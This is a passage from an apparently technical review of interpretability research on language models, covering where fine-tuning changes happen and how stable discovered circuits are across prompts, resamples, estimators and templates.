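| Rule of behaviour | 94 / 94 / 90 | 84 / 88 / 73 | 88 / 90 / 86 | 93 / 88 / 64 |
| Causal relation | 100 / 80 / 50 | 94 / 55 / 28 | 99 / 68 / 50 | 96 / 59 / 45 |
| Procedure | 83 / 69 / 75 | 75 / 34 / 44 | 76 / 62 / 76 | 60 / 59 / 82 |

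The word-learning results show most clearly why a site shouldn't be judged by whether training there succeeds. On direct questions, the model acquired 97.2% of the words with adapters on only the early layers, against 99.7% with adapters on every layer, but its transfer was 44.3 points worse. The early-layer model could usually give the definition but often failed to use it, so the two training methods had not taught the same thing. In the two-weight example, by contrast, both frozen networks learned exactly the same function.

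For other kinds of learning, the best layers to train depended on the behaviour being measured. Among the runs that trained only some layers, training late layers worked best for performing the right action under a rule, but training middle layers worked better for withholding the action when the rule did not apply (86% against 64%). Training late layers on procedures gave the highest boundedness, but partly because the model then called procedures incomplete too readily. It did so on 8.3% of the prompts describing completed procedures, compared with none when all layers were trained.

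### Equalising the number of parameters

With the same rank in every adapted layer, training all 32 layers involves four times as many parameters as training eight, so the transfer gap could come from capacity instead of depth. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two controls that matched the number of trained parameters. One raised the rank of the eight-layer adapters from 8 to 32, to match the 32-layer adapters at rank 8 (32 × 8 = 8 × 32). The other lowered the rank of the 32-layer adapters from 8 to 2, to match the eight-layer adapters at rank 8 (2 × 32 = 8 × 8).

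| Word transfer | All layers | Early layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run: rank 8 in both | 84.9% | 40.6% | 44.3 points |
| Larger early adapters: rank 8 and rank 32 | 76.4% | 51.1% | 25.3 points |
| Smaller full adapters: rank 2 and rank 8 | 52.9% | 64.2% | −11.3 points |

The advantage of training every layer shrinks in the first control and reverses in the second, so the 44.3 points do not measure the effect of depth alone.

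These results are also noisy. Transfer was 40.6% in the main run and 64.2% in the last row, although both used the same early-layer set-up (eight layers at rank 8). In the last row, the standard deviation over three seeds was 22 points. The published interval for the main difference, 37.3 to 48.0 points, was computed by resampling only the three original seeds, so it understates this variation. Early-layer training's advantage in boundedness also disappears in the same control, which used smaller full adapters. Boundedness was 68.0% against 39.7% for full training in the main run, but 46.4% against 51.1% in the control.

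Some results held in all three comparisons. Early layers acquired words best, followed by middle and then late layers, with differences of about 10 points at each step. For facts, training all layers beat training only late layers on transfer by 18.9 points in the main run, and by 20.5 and 20.9 points in the controls. Spreading a fixed number of parameters over the whole network was therefore better for facts than concentrating them in the best single region. But the advantage of middle over early layers on causal transfer fell from 12.9 points to 2.7 in both controls.

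The pattern also depends on the model. Training late layers worked better than training early ones for factual transfer in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tried. For word acquisition, training early layers worked better in four of the models, but was 47.7 points worse in Qwen2.5-14B. Across all the runs, the choice of model accounted for 34.2% of the variation in results and the kind of learning for 25.0%, so findings about where to train one model are a poor guide to another.

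### Why training may not use a site that works

In a restricted run, the trainable weights have to reduce the whole error. In an unrestricted run they share the job, and their share depends on their gradients, not on what they could do alone. For one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the reduction in the loss $L$ is approximately the sum of the contributions from each group of weights $g$:

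$$-\Delta L \approx \eta \sum_g \lVert \nabla_g L \rVert^2.$$

A parameter group with small gradients contributes little at first. Other groups may then remove the error that would have driven its later updates.

Suppose an early weight $e$ and a late weight $l$ both start at zero and produce the output $y = e + 3l$. Training has to raise the output to 10. If only $e$ is trained, it reaches 10 and solves the task. If both are trained, plain gradient descent moves $l$ three times as far as $e$ and stops at $e = 1$ and $l = 3$. The early weight then supplies only 1 of the 10 units, although it supplies all 10 when trained alone.

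The early weight's share of the output also depends on the optimiser. Most language models are trained with some version of Adam, which rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as the others. With Adam, both weights in this example would end at 2.5, and the early weight would supply a quarter of the output. The share therefore isn't a fixed property of the network or the task, and the frozen run doesn't show what it would be under either optimiser.

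### What moves when nothing is frozen

Evidence about what training does has to come from runs in which all the relevant weights can change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned every parameter of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and compared circuits along the way. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in the effects of its edges:

$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{after}} - I_{ij}^{\text{before}} \right|,$$

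where $I_{ij}$ is the effect of patching the edge from $i$ to $j$. In four tasks on Mistral-7B, the distance was two to three times as large for attention as for the MLP blocks. Circuits moved even when the model had solved every example before training, so movement alone is not a sign that a model has learned something new.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference between skills and knowledge. They associate skills, which move easily, with attention, and knowledge, which stays in place, with MLP blocks. The ratio was largest in the two factual tasks, at 2.5 and 2.9, because MLP circuits moved least there. This need not conflict with the hallucination study, in which training attention alone taught the model almost no facts. Circuit distance tracks the effects of edges, and an attention head's effect can change even if its weights do not.

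Measurement error may also explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues repeatedly found circuits in the same model from different samples of the data and correlated the edge rankings. On a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence, the correlation was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for MLP blocks, so attention circuits were less reproducible even with no training in between. Random errors increase circuit distance because it adds up absolute changes. Error is probably not the whole explanation, though. When the IOI training set grew from 500 to 100,000 examples, the correlation for attention rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but attention's circuit distance fell by only about 5%.

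In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how much a circuit's nodes (heads and MLP blocks) and the edges between them changed during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that it initially did badly on, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping the top 5% of edges. Between checkpoints, the share of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the share of nodes that did. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed least.

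The main runs used LoRA, so it matters which matrices had adapters. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that 0.4428% of the parameters were trainable at rank 8. Adapters on every attention and MLP matrix in Pythia-1.4B give exactly that share, while adapters on only the query, key and value matrices would give about 0.11%. Edges also changed more than nodes when the team trained all the parameters. Freezing attention or the MLP blocks therefore does not explain the result.

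Part of the two- to threefold difference between edge changes and node changes may follow from the definitions. A head remains in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so if training replaces nine of a head's ten edges, the head still counts as unchanged. Random errors in the edge scores would produce the same pattern, and Hanna and colleagues' overlap figures for different tasks were also lower for edges than for heads and MLP blocks. The finding is a good reason to compare edges as well as nodes, but it does not show by itself that training mainly rewires existing parts.

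### Equally large random groups

Some researchers find the circuit for a task, then train only its components and freeze the rest. If the model then learns well, that doesn't by itself confirm that they found the right components, because training fewer parameters can help for other reasons, for example by disturbing the model's other abilities less.

The random-group control trains an equally large set of components chosen at random. For a fair comparison, the random set should have the same proportions of attention and MLP components and, ideally, a similar spread over layers. The control needs several random sets, because a single one might be unusually good or bad. A selected group that was no better than random would have a one in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random sets. Researchers can also reverse the control by freezing the circuit in one run and a random set in another, to see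 which impairs learning more.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, training 800 components from the circuit gave higher arithmetic accuracy than training the whole model. Training 800 random components, with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, did about as well. The improvement therefore came from restricting training, not from choosing components in the circuit. Training the circuit's components worked better than training random ones only after the researchers enlarged the circuit.

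*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, found a similar pattern when training 20% of Mistral-7B's weights. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Trained weights | Logical reasoning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random selection | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Selected from the model before training | 87.5% | 55.8% |
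| Selected from a prediction of the model after training | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Training the weights that mattered before fine-tuning worked no better than training random ones on logical reasoning, but scored 12 points higher on arithmetic. Choosing weights from a brief trial of fine-tuning on 1% of the data did far better on both tasks. Full training scored low, but it might do better with other settings, since every method used the same ones and they may have suited it badly.

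The better performance of predicted weights fits the evidence that circuits change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, selection also worked much better on arithmetic when the researchers used the circuit they found after a full training run. Wang, Hu and colleagues similarly gave larger adapters to the five layers whose edges changed most between the original and the fine-tuned model, and in a control they gave them to five random layers. On a number-sequence task, accuracy was 92.2% with the selected layers and 81.7% with the random ones. Part of this gap may come from the learning rate, because their settings list a doubled rate for the selected layers on this task and no separate rate for the random version. On multiplication and division the gap was only 0.5 points.

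Freezing random groups of weights can also separate the benefit of freezing from the benefit of choosing which weights to freeze. Aguilar kept attention frozen throughout and also froze 35.2% of the weights in each MLP matrix. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the three old tasks, which was 0.577 before training.

| Additional frozen MLP weights | Accuracy on old tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.356 |
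| Random | 0.426 |
| Chosen by RIA, a pruning score | 0.429 |
| Chosen by drift-value, Aguilar's score | 0.502 |

All four versions learned about 99% of the new facts. Freezing random weights accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 0.356 to 0.502, and the choice of weights accounts for the other half. The pruning score, which is supposed to identify important weights, was hardly better than choosing weights at random. Without the random group for comparison, its improvement of 0.073 would have looked like evidence that it had found the weights that store old abilities.

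The drift-value score estimates how much updating a weight would disturb the output. Aguilar designed it for transformers because their frozen neurons still read a residual stream that other weights keep changing. In an older type of image network, one can cut the connections from trainable neurons into a frozen group. With 70% of the neurons frozen and these connections cut, a group chosen for its contribution to the original task preserved performance on that task far better than a random group. With the connections left in place, the chosen group did worse than the random one, so freezing a circuit's weights is not enough to preserve its function.

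### What a frozen run can establish

Freezing weights is still a valid experiment: it intervenes on training, just as patching intervenes on a forward pass. If a model learns a task with every MLP weight frozen, then changes to the MLP weights are not necessary for learning it, even if an unrestricted run would have changed mostly MLP weights. Someone who wants to teach a model a format without overwriting facts may find this more useful than knowing which weights an unrestricted run would change.

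The wording of a claim has to match the intervention. Training only the attention weights, with the other parameters frozen, directly tests the claim that "attention weights can learn this format". It does not test whether "fine-tuning changes attention to learn this format" when the other parameters can also change. Ramnauth and Scassellati make only the first kind of claim. They describe their results as a "functional intervention map" and state that these do not imply isolated modules for each kind of learning.

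One successful run is enough to show that a group of parameters can learn a task, but a failed run may only mean that the training was too short or the settings were poor. Gemma-2-9B acquired only 51.2% of the causal relations with 10 training examples per item, even though every layer had an adapter. It acquired 92.7% with 24 examples. If most layers had been frozen in the first run, a researcher could easily have blamed the freezing for the low score.

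To support a claim about where a model learned a task, a researcher can train all the weights and then restore one group at a time to its values before training, as Ward and colleagues did by removing adapters. If restoring either of two groups removes the new behaviour, the behaviour depends on the changes to both, and the model did not learn the task in either group alone.

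## How much a circuit varies from one prompt to the next

A single-prompt study can avoid the problems of rounded and frozen weights, because a researcher can run it on the original model. If patching a head on one IOI sentence lowers the logit difference by 1.5, repeating the run with the same corruption gives the same result. That result can help explain why a model got a particular input wrong, and it proves that the head can affect the answer. But one sentence isn't enough to establish how the model does the task in general, because patching the same head might change the logit difference by only 0.3 on the next sentence.

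### The effect on one prompt and the average effect

If $s_e(x, \tilde x)$ is the effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with corrupted version $\tilde x$, the population effect is its mean over all the prompts that belong to the task. The coefficient of variation (CV) compares the standard deviation across prompts, $\sigma_e$, with that mean:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[s_e(x, \tilde x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{CV}_e = \frac{\sigma_e}{|\mu_e|}.$$

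An edge with a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5. An edge with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half has a mean of 1 and a CV of 1, although its effect is not 1 on any prompt.

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, a CV of about 0.5. Their main text gives the task as IOI, but the plot's caption gives it as greater-than, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They ran and plotted the experiment for both tasks, but only in this model, because exact effects take so much computing.

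Estimating the effects with attribution patching instead often gave a CV above 1. Exact effects contain no estimation error, so their variation reflects real differences between prompts, and a better method will not remove it. The extra variation with attribution patching comes from the gradient estimate, and a better estimator might reduce it.

Averaging over more prompts reduces the uncertainty from both sources. With $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the mean, as a fraction of the mean, is $\mathrm{CV}/\sqrt{n}$. An edge with a CV of 0.5 needs 100 prompts for a standard error of 5%, and an edge with a CV of 1 needs 400. But if the gradient method overestimates an edge's effect on every prompt, the average will be too high however many prompts there are.

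### How often one prompt gives the wrong order

Circuit discovery depends on the ranking of edges, which is harder to get right than it may seem. Suppose edge A has a mean effect of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and edge B has a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Both have a CV of 0.5. If the effects are normally distributed and independent, the difference between them on one prompt has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of

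$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.64.$$

B therefore looks more important than A on about 38% of prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts divides the standard deviation by 10, which reduces the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to about 0.1%. The last column repeats the calculation with both standard deviations doubled, to match the CV of noisier gradient estimates.

| Prompts averaged | Wrong order, CV of 0.5 | Wrong order, CV of 1 |
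|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 44% |
| 10 | 16% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 6% |

Assuming independence overstates how often one prompt gives the wrong order if both edges tend to matter more on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.8 between their effects, the error rate is 25% instead of 38%.

More prompts will not settle every comparison between edges. If two edges had mean scores of 1.00 and 0.98, both with a CV of 0.5, averaging over 100 prompts would still put them in the wrong order 39% of the time. This would matter little for explaining the task, because the edges are almost equally important, but it would lower the Jaccard index between two circuits if the cut-off fell between these edges.

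### Circuits from resampled prompts

The bootstrap is a standard way to measure how much a result depends on the particular sample. For a circuit, it has four steps:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the whole discovery method on it, including the cut-off.
3. Repeat this at least 100 times.
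4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and average the results.

Méloux and colleagues did this with EAP-IG, using 100 resamples and three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

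| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is weak evidence of stability, because the circuit has only one edge. The low scores for Llama on IOI are also hard to interpret. With the same settings, those circuits have about seven edges, so replacing just one lowers the index to 0.75. They also give a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of inputs, so the scores mostly describe the instability of circuits that don't work. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is more informative. Its index is only 0.67, even though the circuit has about 20 edges and gives a different answer from the full model on only 11% of inputs.

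New datasets from the same kind of source gave a higher average index, 0.790. But the share of IOI inputs on which Llama-3.2-1B's circuit gave a different answer from the model fell from 66% to 15%, so the new datasets probably differed from the bootstrap samples in some other way too.

The choice of estimator can matter even more than the sample. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared a circuit from EAP-IG with one from an estimator that averages the gradient at just the clean and corrupted inputs. The circuits had nine and six edges, and their index of 0.071 means they shared only one. Both again disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs. On greater-than, the researchers kept EAP-IG but combined the prompts' scores by their median instead of their sum, and replaced activations with corrupted ones instead of averages. The circuits from before and after these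 changes had an index of 0.086, although both disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs. They had 28 and 10 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36.

The circuit also depends on how strongly the input is corrupted. When the researchers added random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at strengths from 0.01 to 5, the circuits changed, and their overlap varied most at about 0.2. This variation is not purely error, because small and large disturbances test different aspects of the model's behaviour, but a circuit found at one strength may not hold at another.

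The instability is confined to a small part of the network. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. Reporting how often each edge appears is more useful than reporting a single average because it separates the edges that appear consistently from those that don't.

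Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary guideline, calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. In the paper's bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. A fixed threshold is also hard to apply to circuits of very different sizes.

The bootstrap can't measure how a circuit varies between prompts if a study uses only one, because every resample contains the same prompt and the index is always 1. It also can't show how a circuit would change on kinds of prompts missing from the original data.

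### Extreme scores that are mostly harmless

Faithfulness also varies between prompts, sometimes greatly. Wu and colleagues describe a subject-verb prompt for which a 31-edge circuit scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1. When they enlarged the circuit, its score was about 80 away from 1. They had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the poor score can't be due to using an average circuit that didn't fit this prompt.

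They traced most of these extreme scores to prompts on which the full model's output hardly changes, which makes the score unstable. Prompts with smaller changes tended to have worse scores, even though the actual gap between circuit and model also tended to be smaller.

This affects how researchers should average. Suppose the full model's output changes by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's changes by 3.6 and 0.3. The two faithfulness scores are 0.9 and 3.0, with an average of 1.95, which suggests a badly distorted circuit. Adding up the changes before dividing gives a more sensible answer:

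$$\frac{3.6 + 0.3}{4.0 + 0.1} \approx 0.95.$$

Wu and colleagues recommend this pooled version, but a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still score close to 1. Reporting the average size of the gap as well would reveal this.

Other differences between prompts can matter. In one of their tests on GPT-2 small, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. This margin fell to 0.07 with only the circuit found for that prompt, and to −0.22 with only the circuit found for a different prompt, making the wrong form more likely. The two circuits had over 700 edges each and an index of just 0.13. The prompts also had different sentence patterns, which may well explain the failure.

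### Two narrow findings tried on more inputs

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model that should be easy to interpret. It has five layers and was trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer can be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Setting all but 11 MLP neurons to zero left that probability at 95% of its original value, while setting only those 11 to zero reduced it to a fifth.

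They then repeated the search on 15 more prompts. On 14 of these, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the original probability. Counting the one from the first prompt, the successful circuits had a median size of 12 neurons and ranged from 3 to 49. This is good evidence that the first small circuit was not a fluke.

However, the search started afresh on each prompt, so the result does not show that the original 11 neurons work on any other prompt. One could test this by trying the same neurons on other sentences about hungry characters.

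Korznikov and colleagues also used only prompts on which the model gave its answer a probability of at least 80%, so the 15 prompts were not a random sample. If confident predictions tend to need fewer neurons, this choice makes small circuits look more common than they are. For example, if a quarter of all predictions were confident, and small circuits existed for 90% of those but only 40% of the rest, the true share would be 52.5%, but a study of confident prompts would report 90%.

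The measure makes this bias more likely, because keeping 95% of the probability is easier when the model's original probability is very high. If that probability is 99.9%, a circuit that lowers it to 94.9% passes, even though the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 2.9, only 42% of the original. If the original probability is 80%, a circuit has to keep 83% of the log-odds. One of the 99.9% prompts, which ends with a girl looking in the "mirror", needed only three neurons. Removing those three still left 90% of the probability, so the model had other ways to reach the answer. A high probability didn't guarantee a small circuit, since another 99.9% prompt needed 49 neurons.

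An exploratory experiment posted on a forum used a stricter design that kept the same components for every test question. The experimenter used a small set of multiple-choice questions to choose 17 attention heads in a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. On each of 36 new questions, the experimenter copied those heads' activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one. A language model that was not told which version had written each answer rated 27 of the 36 answers as safe, compared with 3 without the copying and 30 for the original model.

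The effect of these 17 heads as a group therefore extends well beyond the questions used to choose them. With 36 questions, the 95% interval for the share of safe answers runs from about 59% to 86%. The test covers only one kind of question and one fine-tuned Qwen model, and it doesn't show that every head matters on every question.

### Testing on prompts that played no part in the search

Held-out prompts are necessary because the edge with the largest measured effect may rank first partly by chance. Suppose 100 edges all have a true mean effect of 0.8, with independent, normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. On a single prompt, the largest of the 100 effects will be about 1.8 on average, more than twice the true mean. If each edge's effect is averaged over 100 prompts, the largest will be about 0.9. In both cases, the selected edge's effect will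 average about 0.8 on new prompts.

The researcher splits the prompts before searching for a circuit, chooses the components and cut-off using one part, and then tests that circuit, unchanged, on the other. Reporting the result for each held-out prompt, as well as the average, shows whether the circuit works moderately well everywhere or very well on some prompts and not at all on others. If the researcher changes the circuit after seeing the held-out results, the next test needs new prompts.

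### An estimator that follows the activations

Wu and colleagues try to reduce the part of the variation that comes from estimation error. EAP-IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the total change in an edge's activation. But on the way from the corrupted to the clean input, an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that particular step. If $a^k$ is the activation after step $k$ and $g^k$ the gradient there, the two scores over $K$ steps are

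$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

The CEAP sum approximates a quantity called conductance. The example below rescales one from the paper's proof and shows how the difference can reverse a ranking. The gradient stays constant within each of the three steps.

| | Activation changes | Gradients | EAP-IG | CEAP | True contribution |
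|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 3.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge B | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of edge A's activation change happens in the middle step, where it doesn't affect the output. EAP-IG still counts that change towards A's score and ranks A above B.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, as in this example, and that the EAP-IG score may rank them incorrectly. In a real network, later layers combine the contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there.

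They tested the method on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs. CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, and the two methods needed a similar amount of computation. CEAP circuits were not consistently more faithful.

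CEAP therefore makes the search more repeatable but does not clearly find better circuits. It also cannot remove the variation in exact effects between prompts. If an edge has an effect of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, even a perfect estimator will give those same values.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, aim for a guarantee that a circuit would survive changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method that ignores the order of the prompts:

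1. Delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability $p$, such as 95%.
2. Run the discovery method on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is in the circuit.
4. Include an edge if a statistical test shows that it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of such runs, such as 90%. Exclude it if the test shows that it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, leave it undecided, which also keeps it out of the final circuit.

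The guarantee covers up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing a prompt:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, this gives $r = 9$. For example, if someone adds nine prompts, random deletion removes all nine in $0.95^9$, or 63%, of runs, and those runs are unaffected. At worst, the other 37% all switch to vote against an edge. An edge that had more than 90% of the votes would still have more than 53%, which is a majority. A tenth prompt could reduce its share to just below half.

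The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because the vote shares come from a finite number of runs. It is also slightly weaker than the headline claim that the circuit stays unchanged. The proof shows that each included edge keeps its majority, but an edge could still fall from 91% to 54% of the votes, and the procedure would then leave it undecided because it no longer meets the 90% threshold.

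The guaranteed number of changes was only one in the main tests on image models, but it ranged from 8 to 59 for GPT-2 small, where discovery used 100 prompts. The larger numbers come from randomly deleting 99% of the prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of runs. The votes therefore depend partly on how the software handles an empty dataset.

Such a circuit is close to a list of the edges that appear in almost every small-sample circuit. This can be useful, but it is different from a list of the edges with the largest average effects. An edge that matters a lot on half the prompts and not at all on the others may have a large average effect and still be left out because it appears in too few of the small-sample circuits.

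On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits solved the IOI test prompts as accurately as EAP-IG circuits, with 58% fewer edges. They still contained roughly 4,200 edges, about 13% of the network. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% with circuits of almost the same size. Anani and colleagues chose the deletion rate and threshold that gave the best accuracy on each task, so these gains may be somewhat optimistic.

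The extra computing can be modest. In a test on an image model, 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one, because the software computed each image's scores once and reused them. A bootstrap can reuse scores in the same way whenever the discovery method averages scores from separate prompts.

The guarantee covers a circuit's stability but not its correctness. A method that returned the same edges for every task would get a perfect vote and a Jaccard index of 1 under the bootstrap. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for the Jaccard index, so they also checked that their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. The guarantee also holds for only a limited number of changes to the prompts. Nine changes to a set of 100 prompts cover a few unusual or badly chosen examples, but not a new dataset in which every sentence is phrased differently.

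## Whether rephrased prompts use different circuits

A circuit can be stable across thousands of prompts and still depend on their wording. If every IOI prompt follows the pattern "When [A] and [B] went to the [place], [B] gave a [object] to", a larger sample adds new names and places but no new sentence structure. This reduces sampling noise, but the circuit has still been tested on only one template.

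### What a larger sample can't average out

Suppose an edge's average effect differs from template to template, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and its effect also varies between prompts within a template, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$. With $T$ randomly chosen templates and $n$ prompts from each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Tn}}.$$

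More prompts per template reduce only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the standard errors are:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.071 |

To test whether rephrasing a prompt changes the circuit, a hundred prompts from ten templates are far more informative than 10,000 prompts from one. Bootstrapping the prompts of a single template would not reveal differences between templates. Researchers also tend to write their templates by hand, so ten templates may resemble each other more than ten random phrasings of the task would.

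### Two groups of sentences with almost no shared edges

Wu and colleagues used their conductance-based estimator to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, drawn from several templates. They then compared every pair of circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group and almost none across groups.

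The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M, but not always as sharply. In the greater-than task, the templates appear to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, and the circuits changed gradually across the digits 1 to 9. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the network, the circuits did not reach the faithfulness that the researchers required elsewhere.

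The agreement templates differ in style and in where the noun that determines the verb appears. In 6 of the 15 templates, it is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" (which might continue "likes"). In the other 9 it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and". When the noun comes last, its information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. When it comes earlier, attention heads have to move the information there. This could explain the two groups, and if so, there is a good reason for the model to use partly different components. Wu and colleagues see the different circuits as a sign of redundant algorithms, because a person could handle all the sentences with one rule.

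A different method gives similar results for IOI. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by prompt format. In GPT-2, the clusters depended strongly on whether the recipient's name came first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). In Pythia, they depended more on the surface wording.

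One possible remedy is to train models with most of their weights set to zero, in the hope that every template will have to use the same few remaining connections. Wu and colleagues tested this on models trained to write code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and the other is to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates, where each circuit contains about 5% of the network's edges.

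| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Of the sparse models, the one with 3.7 million non-zero weights is closest to the ordinary model in test loss, and its circuits for rephrased prompts overlap no more than the ordinary model's do. This overlap rises as the sparse models get sparser, but so does the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Each remaining component may simply be used for more tasks.

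These circuits are much less distinct than the two groups in the agreement task. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.31 share almost half their edges, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 5%.

Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for it "may be an unattainable goal". They also warn that changing a circuit found on known templates may not have the intended effect on new ones. The evidence supports the warning better than the conclusion. Researchers can't test every template, just as they can't test every prompt, but a good sample of templates could show how often a circuit works. The 15 agreement patterns also fell into only two groups. If a few groups covered nearly all phrasings of a task, a researcher could describe each group.

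### Why paraphrases produced an overlap of 0.80

Méloux and colleagues also rephrased their prompts, and the resulting circuits had an average index of 0.799. That is slightly higher than the 0.790 they found with new datasets and much higher than their bootstrap result. The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the almost separate circuits in the agreement task.

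The paraphrase average covers five combinations of model and task, with indices from 0.64 for greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.89 for IOI in GPT-2 small. It excludes subject-verb agreement because Méloux and colleagues considered those prompts too simple to rephrase.

Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide a complete split between templates. Suppose prompts from one template use edges 1 to 100 and prompts from another use edges 101 to 200. Two datasets that each contain an even mixture will both produce a circuit with all 200 edges, so the index is 1. If circuits for single prompts are compared instead, the index is 1 for about half the pairs and 0 for the rest. The IOI prompts in the study come from a generator with several sentence patterns, so the averaged circuits could hide such a split.

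The size of the change in wording also matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two levels of paraphrase in models that grade or classify text. Rewording only the instruction changed the circuits about as much as using different data. In one case, the top 200 edges had an overlap index of 0.749 after rewording, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 between circuits from two halves of the same dataset. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points. In the worst case, the circuits before and after the change were about as different as circuits for two separate tasks. Rewording only the instruction is therefore a weak test of whether a circuit depends on its template.

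A researcher has to change one feature of the wording at a time to find out which one matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) constructs datasets for this purpose. In one set, the target moves from the first to the eighth place in a list while the rest of the template stays fixed. In another, the same addition problem appears in several phrasings.

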